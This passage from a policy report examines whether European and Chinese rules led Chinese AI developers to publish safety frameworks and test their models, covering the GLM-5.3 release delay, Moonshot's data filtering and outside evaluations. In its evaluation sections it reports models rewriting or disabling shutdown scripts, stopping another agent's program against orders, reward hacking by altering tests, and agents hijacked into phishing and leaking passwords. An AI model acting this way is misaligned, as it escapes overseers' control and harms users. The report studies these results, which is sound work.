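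It may not hold for long. In December 2025 SoftBank switched on a cluster of 1,224 Nvidia chips, which SB Intuitions uses to develop Sarashina. SoftBank plans to expand it to more than 4,000 chips and 10.6 × 10^18 operations per second, according to SB Intuitions' *SoftBank Corp. Launches AI Computing Platform Powered by NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* (2025). If training used 40% of that capacity, a plausible rate for a large run, the time needed to reach the threshold would be

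10^25 ÷ (0.4 × 10.6 × 10^18) ≈ 2.4 million seconds, or 27 days

SoftBank could cross the European threshold in about three months with its original 1,224 chips, but it would have to devote the whole cluster to one model, which it may never do.

SoftBank (2025) plans to distil a large model into a lighter one, which many customers will use instead. The large model could fall under Article 55 of the EU AI Act if SoftBank offered it in Europe. The lighter model would need its own safety tests, because it may learn the large model's abilities but not its refusals.

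A developer's training compute is also a poor guide to the risks from its agents. Sakana AI's self-editing programs ran on language models that other companies had trained, so no one could have predicted what the programs did from Sakana AI's own training compute.

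## What Chinese developers published before and after

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The organisers had approached others, according to Singer (2025) in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*. Two more start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed later, but most large Chinese developers made their promises at home. On 24 December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu and MiniMax, endorsed AI Safety Commitments from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. This industry body works closely with CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry.

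### Two similar pledges

Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, because the two texts share several commitments and some identical wording. They differ most in what signatories must publish.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess severe risks throughout a model's life, including before release | Run rigorous safety tests such as red-teaming, with dedicated safety teams |
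| Limits | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, and stop if safeguards can't keep a model below them | Identify and reduce risks throughout development |
| Publication | A safety framework, and how the company is carrying it out | The model's capabilities and limitations, with room for outside oversight |

DeepSeek and Alibaba therefore broke no promise by not publishing a safety framework, but Zhipu and MiniMax broke theirs. The Chinese pledge is more demanding in other areas, with fuller requirements for protecting data and infrastructure and a line on safety measures for open-source releases, which matters for companies that release their model weights.

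CAICT followed up on the pledge by asking signatories to describe their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025, according to Concordia AI. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and gave OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks as examples. No American law required such frameworks at that time, so the foreign influence came from other companies' voluntary practice. Chinese signatories also had a domestic reason to take the pledge seriously, because recommendations from the same alliance had earlier contributed to China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

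Observers disagree about how well the companies kept their promises. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) says that none of the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul had fulfilled those commitments, and that DeepSeek was missing from a slightly expanded version of the Chinese pledge in July 2025. A reader replied under the article that the July document was only a plan for future work, which companies had not yet been due to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had disclosed that same month how they were carrying out the original Chinese pledge. The article and the reader could both be right about the main point, since a company can report on its safety team to a Chinese industry body without having delivered the framework it promised in Seoul.

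### Who has a safety framework

As of December 2026, none of the seven Chinese developers is known to have published a safety framework. In late 2025, METR still listed Zhipu and MiniMax as Seoul signatories without one, and *Kimi OK Computer*, an entry in the AI Agent Index's 2025 survey of AI agents, records none at Moonshot. A July 2026 review found none at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. There is less evidence for Tencent and ByteDance, which never signed in Seoul and so don't appear on lists that track those commitments.

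The closest Chinese equivalent is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It has "yellow lines", which give early warning, and "red lines", which mark intolerable risk. The two organisations also used the framework to evaluate Chinese and foreign models, and published the results. The laboratory used testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute for these evaluations. According to Elmgren and colleagues, Chinese researchers had previously done little work on risks such as strategic deception and biological weapons.

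But neither organisation can stop DeepSeek or Alibaba from releasing a model. The framework becomes a company's commitment only if the company adopts it, names its own thresholds and says who will enforce them. Any of the seven could do this with little effort, because the text is freely available and Chinese specialists helped write it.

The reluctance must therefore have another cause. Singer suggests that red lines could look too restrictive while Beijing wants to show that it welcomes AI. Customers, journalists and regulators can also hold a published threshold against the company later. Chinese developers may also test without telling anyone. Chow reports in *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* that a person familiar with the matter told the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek had evaluated its models internally for "frontier risks". Chow adds that Chinese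 companies, unlike American ones, don't announce such findings. One anonymous source is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to treat DeepSeek's silence as proof that it does no testing.

### What DeepSeek disclosed, and to whom

DeepSeek has responded to requirements from a Chinese regulator, a scientific journal and European law in less than two years, and provided different information in each case.

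DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 explained in detail how the company had trained the model to reason, but reported no safety test results. DeepSeek wrote that a late stage of training was meant to make R1 more helpful and harmless. It mentioned the effect of safety training mainly as a drawback, because R1 had begun refusing some questions on a Chinese test of factual knowledge and so scored lower. DeepSeek had no obligation to publish more, because the EU's duties were seven months away and China's filing process doesn't require developers to publish their test results.

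China's labelling rules prompted the next disclosure. On 1 September 2025, the day they took effect, DeepSeek said it was implementing them. It announced that it was labelling AI-generated content and published an explanation of how its models work and how it trains them. The explanation covers the stages of training, the general sources of data and limitations such as hallucination. It may help an ordinary user, but it contains no results that an outside specialist could check.

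Peer review led DeepSeek to publish far more about R1's safety. On 17 September 2025, *Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Reviewers had questioned the lack of safety information, and DeepSeek added a long safety report to the supplementary material. The company had tested R1 on public safety benchmarks and 1,120 questions of its own. It had also tested the model in 50 languages and against jailbreaks. It compared the results with those of rival models and rated R1's safety as moderate, roughly level with that of a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

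DeepSeek acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, that better reasoning made such plans more workable, and that anyone could fine-tune a public model to remove its protections. R1 did much better in safety tests with DeepSeek's "risk control system", which checks conversations for dangerous content, but this system runs on the company's own service and doesn't come with the downloaded weights. The tests mostly measured whether R1 would answer harmful questions, not how much its answers would help someone build a weapon.

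DeepSeek's V4 documentation, which follows the EU's form, has no such safety results. *Nature* therefore led DeepSeek to publish more safety evidence than European law did, although the journal has no legal power over the company. The reason is probably that *Nature*'s reviewers wanted to see results and could recommend rejecting the paper, whereas a developer can complete the EU's form for a model below the systemic-risk threshold without running any dangerous-capability test. This suggests that DeepSeek will produce safety results when someone whose approval it wants insists on them, which is mildly encouraging for regulators.

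In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered DeepSeek's work on reward hacking by agents. An agent hacks its reward when it finds a way to score well in training without doing the task, for example by altering the test that its code is supposed to pass. This is an alignment problem because the agent is pursuing something its developer didn't intend. DeepSeek also has a commercial reason to fix it, since customers don't want a coding agent that cheats. Z.ai has tried to prevent the same behaviour in its training. No European or Chinese rule specifically requires this work, so product quality is the simplest explanation for it.

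### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights because the model had become too good at hacking. The gains over GLM-5.2 came entirely from later training on longer and more varied simulated tasks. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company wrote that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The table gives Z.ai's results.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's strongest model |
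|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding and confirming flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed in 2 and 6 hours, out of 869 | 29 and 39 | 105 and 130 | 181 and 247 |

(The model card labels Anthropic's model Fable 5. The Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen call it Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations.)

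The improvement was partly intended, since Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the surprise was how much the model's ability to build attacks also grew.

Z.ai said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. The safeguards it described were a system that screens risky requests, another that monitors the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. They were meant to distinguish attacks from legitimate work such as fixing bugs or authorised security testing. Selected partners got access first, and Z.ai planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese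 laboratory that had previously cited safety in public as a reason for delaying open weights.

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August. Z.ai's Zixuan Li said the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's cyber capabilities, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The model card reports hacking scores but no results from that evaluation. Z.ai hasn't shown that the safeguards worked better on 28 August than they had on 14 August. In *GLM-5.3*, Cornelißen (2026) concluded that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved, and considered the real news to be that a company that usually releases quickly had chosen to delay at all.

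Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under an MIT licence, but GLM-5.3 has its own licence. A company that sells access to AI models and has annual revenue above $10 billion, counting its affiliates, must pass a security review by Z.ai before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. A criminal group with a few servers does not need a review, so the requirement looks more like a way to manage the largest cloud companies, which compete with Z.ai's paid service, than a barrier to hackers.

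The licence's compulsory review for some companies probably disqualifies GLM-5.3 from the AI Act's open-source exemption, which would give Z.ai more legal duties in Europe. A company designing the release around European law would have had good reason to avoid the review clause.

Of the three safeguards, only the training to refuse is part of the released weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release. A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but if the result is even roughly right, the model was still easy to misuse after those two weeks.

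Z.ai had a serious argument for releasing it anyway, which was that small security teams and volunteers who maintain open-source software also need strong tools. It said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 after American models declined to help. Cornelißen adds that attackers gain less than the headlines suggest, because even the most compressed version of GLM-5.3 takes up 217 gigabytes, and anyone with suitable hardware could also afford a subscription to a commercial model. But a commercial provider can cut off a customer who is attacking a hospital, which nobody can do once the attacker has downloaded the model.

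By the five signs, this is the clearest case of a Chinese developer changing a release decision because of a test result, though a modest one. When Z.ai announced the delay, it gave the approximate length, which suggests that it expected to publish the model whatever the evaluation found. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reported that Z.ai also released GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters, with open weights the day before the delay ended. Z.ai has not published a framework, so nothing commits it to delaying its next model if that model scores higher still.

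Z.ai cited no law as a reason, and it isn't clear that European law required it to test GLM-5.3 for severe risks. The model uses 40 billion parameters for each token, so pre-training would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations at about 42 trillion tokens. Z.ai pre-trained GLM-5, the first model in the series, on 28.5 trillion tokens, which works out at 6.8 × 10^24 operations. Z.ai did a lot of further training after that, which may have brought the total up to the threshold.

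### Moonshot's filtered model

Moonshot responded to the same danger by reducing its new model's hacking ability. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, its most capable model, on 24 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Moonshot had removed cybersecurity material from the training data and from the simulated tasks it used for reinforcement learning. It said it did not want to release open weights that would push the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks.

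InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reported that the filtered model scored 81% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. This is a real reduction, since the filtered model failed about twice as often, but it could still do harm and was better at hacking than Moonshot's previous model.

The method matters more than the size of the reduction because it changes the weights themselves and can be harder to reverse than refusal training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from the training data of small language models, and the models then resisted long attempts to teach it back. Hacking knowledge may be harder to filter out, since someone who understands code well already knows much of what an attacker needs.

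Moonshot also had to produce an unfiltered version for comparison, and it gave up some performance on security work that customers might have paid for. Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore better evidence of investment in alignment than a policy document would be. It is the strongest example among the seven Chinese developers of a change to the model itself, although a single release doesn't show that Moonshot does this regularly.

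Moonshot made the announcement eight days after Beijing proposed to ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI. The published draft can't have been the original reason for the filtering, because Moonshot must have prepared the data and trained the model earlier. Officials might have raised their concerns privately before then. Foreign testing could also have contributed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that British and American government testers had examined Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, in July and found that it helped with offensive cyber operations without resisting. A company that wants foreign customers has a reason to avoid the same finding about its next model.

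### ByteDance's new department

In August 2026, ByteDance reportedly formed a department for AI data and safety. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) places it at the same level as Seed, the division that builds ByteDance's models. The department's head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. This is probably the "new safety department" in Concordia AI's October brief.

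The department's description includes less safety work than its name suggests. It grew out of a data team from 2023, and it finds, generates and cleans training data, sets standards for it and checks its quality. None of this work tests whether a Seed model can help with a cyberattack, and ByteDance has not said that Wang can stop a release. But because the department controls training data, it could keep dangerous material out, as Moonshot did. If ByteDance reports a model trained on filtered data or a delayed launch in the next year or two, the reorganisation will look more significant.

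### Which pressures fit the record

As sceptics of foreign regulation would expect, European law has led Chinese developers to publish several documents but, so far, no safety tests. The documents include DeepSeek's V4 documentation and training-content summaries from MiniMax, Tencent and ByteDance.

Chinese rules explain DeepSeek's labels and its account of its training methods, but not why anyone would test for hacking. They also led to a much more disruptive change in July 2026, when Alibaba took Qwen's agent features offline until it worked out how to comply with new rules on AI companions and other humanlike services. ByteDance did the same with Doubao's, according to Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026). No foreign rule is known to have made either company withdraw a product feature at home.

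The GLM-5.3 delay and Moonshot's filtering are harder to attribute. European influence is possible, since the AI Office gained its power to impose fines twelve days before Z.ai announced the delay. It is less likely, though, because both companies justified their decisions by cyberattacks alone, which are only one of the four risks in the Code of Practice. Either company could have sent Brussels a fuller assessment in confidence, but there is no public evidence of this.

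Judging by the draft export controls, a focus on hacking fits Beijing's concerns better, but it fits the example of American competitors just as well. Anthropic had restricted its most capable hacking model to vetted defenders, and Z.ai announced its own staged access in similar language. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to Z.ai's announcement while warning that open-weight models with such skills would make cyberattacks considerably worse. At the time, Z.ai was winning customers among Western developers, the people most likely to read that warning, so it had a reputation to protect.

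The models' new abilities were probably necessary for both decisions, since neither company had announced anything similar for a weaker model, but they weren't sufficient. In Z.ai's own comparison, an August version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 83.3% on CyberGym, barely below GLM-5.3, yet Wagner knew of no other Chinese laboratory that had publicly delayed releasing its weights for safety reasons. The comparison has no score for V4-Pro on building attacks, where GLM-5.3 had improved most, so DeepSeek may have had less to worry about. It also had less to lose, because it depends much less than Z.ai on selling its models to foreign customers.

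## What outside tests and ratings show about the models

If foreign rules have led developers to invest in alignment, the models a developer released after becoming exposed to those rules should refuse more harmful requests and resist manipulation better than its earlier ones, for users in Chengdu as well as in Berlin. Companies publish too few safety results for outsiders to check this from company figures alone. China Economic Review (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them, and only nine had results available by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, but public evidence about most of these models has to come from outside the companies.

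### American tests of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Commerce Department, published its first comparison of Chinese and American models in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that when testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

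CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an outsider's instructions divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

The most secure of the three models, R1-0528, came out in May 2025. DeepSeek released V3.1, another of the three, that August, about three weeks after the EU's duties for model makers began, and it did worse. This small comparison is weak evidence against European influence, because three weeks is far too short to retrain a model and V3.1 is well below the threshold for the AI Act's safety duties. It does show that newer models aren't automatically safer.

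CAISI belongs to a rival government, and its political superiors are open about the results they want. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its findings with the line "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". This is a reason to be careful about which comparisons CAISI chooses and how it presents them, but not a good reason to dismiss its measurements, since Chinese testers later found some of the same weaknesses and CAISI's next set of safeguard results was more favorable to a Chinese developer.

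### GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that Z.ai released in June 2026, two months before the EU could impose fines. The testers gave the model 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. It refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

GLM-5.2 did much worse when the testers gave it tasks instead of questions. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved building attacks on software flaws. Ten is a small sample, but if the tasks were independent, a model that refuses a quarter of such tasks would have only about a 6% chance of refusing none of them. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones.

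GLM-5.2 did best on hijacking, where none of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, the model appeared to resist them longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones.

Commercial pressure explains GLM-5.2's results better than European law does, because the model was strongest where paying customers have the most to lose. A company that lets an agent read its email badly wants protection against hijacking, but it probably cares much less whether the agent refuses questions about pathogens, which is closer to the focus of the EU's Code of Practice. Z.ai's large paid service could also be why it did better than other Chinese developers, though this evidence comes from only one model.

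CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without added filters, but it tested the closed American models with the filters their customers get, so part of the gap between them comes from filters rather than training. Z.ai's own service might well have done better. But users can remove refusal training from open weights, so the results are a minimum estimate of how easy the model is to misuse.

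CAISI has published less about DeepSeek's newer models. Its May evaluation of V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) measured capability and cost, and placed the model about eight months behind the American frontier. The evaluation gives no new figure to compare with the 94%.

### Kimi and differences between languages

CAISI's two assessments of Moonshot's Kimi models include no jailbreak or hijacking rates either. The first, of Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, covered capability and censorship. CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and fewer in Spanish and Arabic.

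Kimi K2 Thinking has one set of weights but behaves differently depending on the language. This matters for one argument for the Brussels effect, which is that a safety improvement in open weights reaches every country. A developer could in principle train refusals thoroughly in the languages its foreign regulators read and less thoroughly in others. There is no sign that Moonshot did this, but a test in English alone would not catch it. The censorship result is what one would expect if Chinese content rules mainly shaped how the model answers Chinese users.

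The British government's AI Security Institute joined CAISI for the second assessment, in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights of Kimi K3. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the testers had the model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack.

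K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. It came out a month after GLM-5.2 and was better at hacking, but apparently no more likely to refuse. In this one area, the most capable Chinese open-weight models were becoming more dangerous faster than their developers were improving the safeguards. Later, Moonshot filtered its next model and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks.

### Chinese tests of DeepSeek

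In November 2026 DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to look for severe risks in its flagship model, V4 Pro, and let it publish the results. No foreign rule is known to have led a Chinese developer to do this before. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the August version of the model with the April version and three competitors. DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and had no right to change or block the findings.

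The August version was substantially safer than its predecessor. Its dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

The model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to it. Extra guardrails around the model restored 18 to 47 points, depending on the area, but the guardrails are not included with the downloaded weights. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that FAR.AI, an American research group, had earlier called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle.

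The loss-of-control results are harder to interpret. V4 Pro showed little ability to copy or improve itself, or to act covertly for long. Without guardrails, however, it rewrote shutdown scripts to keep itself running in 40% of the relevant cases, compared with 12% with guardrails. Concordia AI warns that the model often seemed to recognise this kind of test. This could bias the results in either direction, because a model that recognises a test may behave unusually well or treat the situation as a game.

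Fangcun AI, a Beijing group with roots at Tsinghua University, got a similar result in October from a smaller model, V4.1 Flash, without funding or special access from DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2%. The model seems mostly to have been trying to finish its work, which is reassuring only if users give that instruction. In another test, it stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite orders to leave that agent alone. Fangcun also found that V4.1 Flash was safer than earlier V4 models in several respects, and that the model often appeared to notice it was being tested.

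Several hints suggest that European law played a part in the test DeepSeek paid for. "Systemic risk" is the AI Act's own term, and V4 Pro's training probably took it just past the Act's threshold for models with such risk. The five areas cover most of what signatories to the Code of Practice must assess, including harmful manipulation. Concordia AI was one of 20 organisations that the EU's AI Office chose for a workshop on who should be allowed to do such evaluations.

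But Concordia AI designed the tests, so the choice of areas to test may reflect its interests more than DeepSeek's legal worries. China's voluntary safety framework also covers loss of control. The assessment appeared three months after the August model, whereas the Code expects a company to assess a model before releasing it. DeepSeek has given no public reason for commissioning the work. Even so, the assessment is the best public sign so far that European rules may have led a Chinese developer to test a model and not just describe one. A similar assessment of DeepSeek's next model, finished before launch, would make the case much stronger.

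Stan reports that Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release in November. That is the right time to test, because the results can at least change the release decision.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor and the state benchmark

Concordia AI also runs a monitor that tracks many developers over time. It uses benchmarks and red-teaming to measure how far models could be misused and how they behave in tests relevant to loss of control. The first edition, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, 40% of models scored above 80 for their safeguards and 20% scored below 60, and only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 on every test. Models did worse on honesty, with only four scoring above 80 on a benchmark that checks whether a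 model misrepresents what it believes, and 30% scoring below 50.

Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse had been improving in the first quarter of the year, but safety in the loss-of-control tests had stagnated.

The pattern is consistent with developers working on what their customers, journalists and regulators can easily see. A refusal is simple to demonstrate, and almost every government wants models to refuse help with weapons. There is much less outside pressure to make an agent accept being switched off. The EU's Code asks signatories to assess both misuse and loss of control, so if the Code were driving the improvement on misuse, one would expect some progress on loss of control as well. This is limited evidence against the Code's influence, because misuse is also the easier problem technically.

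In August, Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold, with several models crossing a key threshold. It had launched a second version of the monitoring platform in July, so some of the increase may come from new tests or a new way of scoring. An index like this can also rise when models become more capable, even if their safeguards haven't weakened. The August figures are therefore not evidence that developers cut their safety work after the EU gained its power to fine, or that the May improvement had been reversed.

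CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry, runs the state-backed benchmark that added tests for deception and loss of control in February 2026. CAICT usually doesn't name the models it tests, so readers can see how Chinese models do on average but not whether Alibaba, which has customers in Europe, did better than a company with none. Companies may be more willing to take part if a bad score won't embarrass them, but anonymity also removes most of the commercial pressure to improve.

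### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute rates companies rather than models, and its ratings of the Chinese companies mostly fell over the first half of 2026. The table shows overall grades from two editions, plus grades from the summer edition in two of the six categories.

| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer score (out of 4.3) | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
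|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | C- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 | F | F |

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts read evidence on 37 indicators and grade the companies in the categories they know best. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the experts' grades within each category, then averages the six category grades. The evidence comes from public sources and a company survey, which Z.ai answered and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes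 that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, though it leaves the grading to the panel.

Z.ai's fall from D to D- was small. It finished 0.12 below the 1.0 needed for a D, and a D- instead of an F in one category would have almost closed the gap. Between the two editions, the institute also added a panellist and two indicators, on major incidents and military use, and these changes in method could easily account for a drop that small. DeepSeek's fall to F was larger, but the changes may also have affected its grade.

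Current harms is the category that most directly reflects the models' behaviour, drawing on several safety benchmarks as well as matters such as privacy and the new indicators. Z.ai and Alibaba both got a C- there, ahead of Meta. The panel praised Alibaba for stronger benchmark results than expected and for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendencies to misbehave. The Chinese companies' overall grades may understate how safe their models are, because the companies lose marks mostly in other categories, for having no safety framework, no whistleblowing policy and little published testing.

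Using these grades to judge the effect of European law is also somewhat circular. One indicator records whether a company signed the EU's Code of Practice, and another records its reporting to the G7's Hiroshima process. A company could score slightly higher by signing the Code and changing nothing else. The panel also can't see what a company tells the AI Office in confidence.

The summer grades use evidence available up to 3 June 2026, two months before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, so they cannot be used to judge whether the threat of fines worked. They also do not cover GLM-5.2, the GLM-5.3 delay or DeepSeek's outside assessment. The next edition will have much more information on all three.

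### Mistral and the American frameworks

Mistral, which has its headquarters in Paris, scored last. It failed five of the six categories and got a D- in the other, even though it has a European regulator nearby and can't leave the European market as easily as DeepSeek can. This suggests that exposure to the AI Act is not enough to make a developer careful. The institute recommends that Mistral publish a full safety framework and improve its weak benchmark results.

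That result rules out only a simple version of the Brussels effect. Nobody knows how Mistral would have scored without the Act, and it wasn't in the winter edition, so there is no earlier grade to compare. Regulators also could not yet fine anyone when evidence collection ended. Still, the result suggests that a developer's own priorities and resources can easily outweigh a legal duty that nobody is enforcing.

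The American companies provide better evidence of the effect of compliance deadlines. As EU and US deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks. All five scored higher for frameworks than any Chinese company, none of which is known to have a framework or to fall under California's law. Legal duties therefore probably lead companies to write safety documents, although these five had also made voluntary promises.

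Reviewers thought the documents were weak on enforcement. Some lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who can stop a release. Four of the five companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. xAI, which signed the Code's safety chapter, fell from a D to an F overall. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a separate rating of twelve developers, found that a company combining every good practice its peers already used would score only 54%, three times the median of about 18%.

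A Chinese developer that copied the average American safety framework to satisfy EU regulators would therefore gain little more than a presentable document. It could do considerably better by combining the best parts of several frameworks.

### The gap for Korea and Japan

Neither the CAISI assessments above nor the Future of Life Institute's index covers a Korean or Japanese developer. CAISI tested Chinese models because the White House told it to, and the Future of Life Institute chooses companies mainly because they are at or near the frontier. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* includes Naver among its twelve developers, but it rates published documents, not models. The scores that Korean and Japanese developers publish mostly come from tests they wrote, helped to write or graded themselves, and SK Telecom's outside test in Barcelona lasted only a day.

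Government safety institutes, including Japan's and Korea's, have tested models together. Their 2025 exercise covered ten languages, including Japanese and Korean, but the models came from Western companies. The results could therefore show whether a Western model's safeguards work in Korean, but not whether LG's do.

The shortage of outside tests matters most for Korea, where developers publish more and have begun to compare their models with foreign ones. A foreign institute could already test LG's K-EXAONE without asking the company, because LG releases the weights, but it would need NTT's cooperation to test tsuzumi. Until someone runs such tests, the claim that Korean or Japanese models have become safer since 2024 rests almost entirely on the developers' word.

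### What the results can say about cause

DeepSeek's newest models appear safer than the ones it released in spring 2026, the one change that the tests support fairly well. Two Chinese groups found this separately, one of them without funding from DeepSeek. The August version of V4 Pro came out less than two weeks after the AI Office could start imposing fines. DeepSeek must have done most of the work before then, perhaps with the deadline in mind, but in the same months it also faced pressure from Chinese regulators, American publicity about its weaknesses and competition from Z.ai.

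None of the public tests covered here compares what a developer serves to Europeans with what it serves at home. That would require sending identical requests, in several languages, to a company's European and Chinese services, and then to the model weights run outside those services.

Models can also be compared over time, because old open-weight versions remain available. A tester could put the same unpublished questions to R1, V3.1 and both versions of V4 Pro, and to successive versions of GLM, Qwen and EXAONE. Some of these models predate the EU's duties, and their developers differ in how much they sell abroad. The American company Gray Swan already keeps its questions private and has published reports on 78 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. If refusals rose mainly among developers with European customers, that would be much stronger evidence of European influence than the current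 results.
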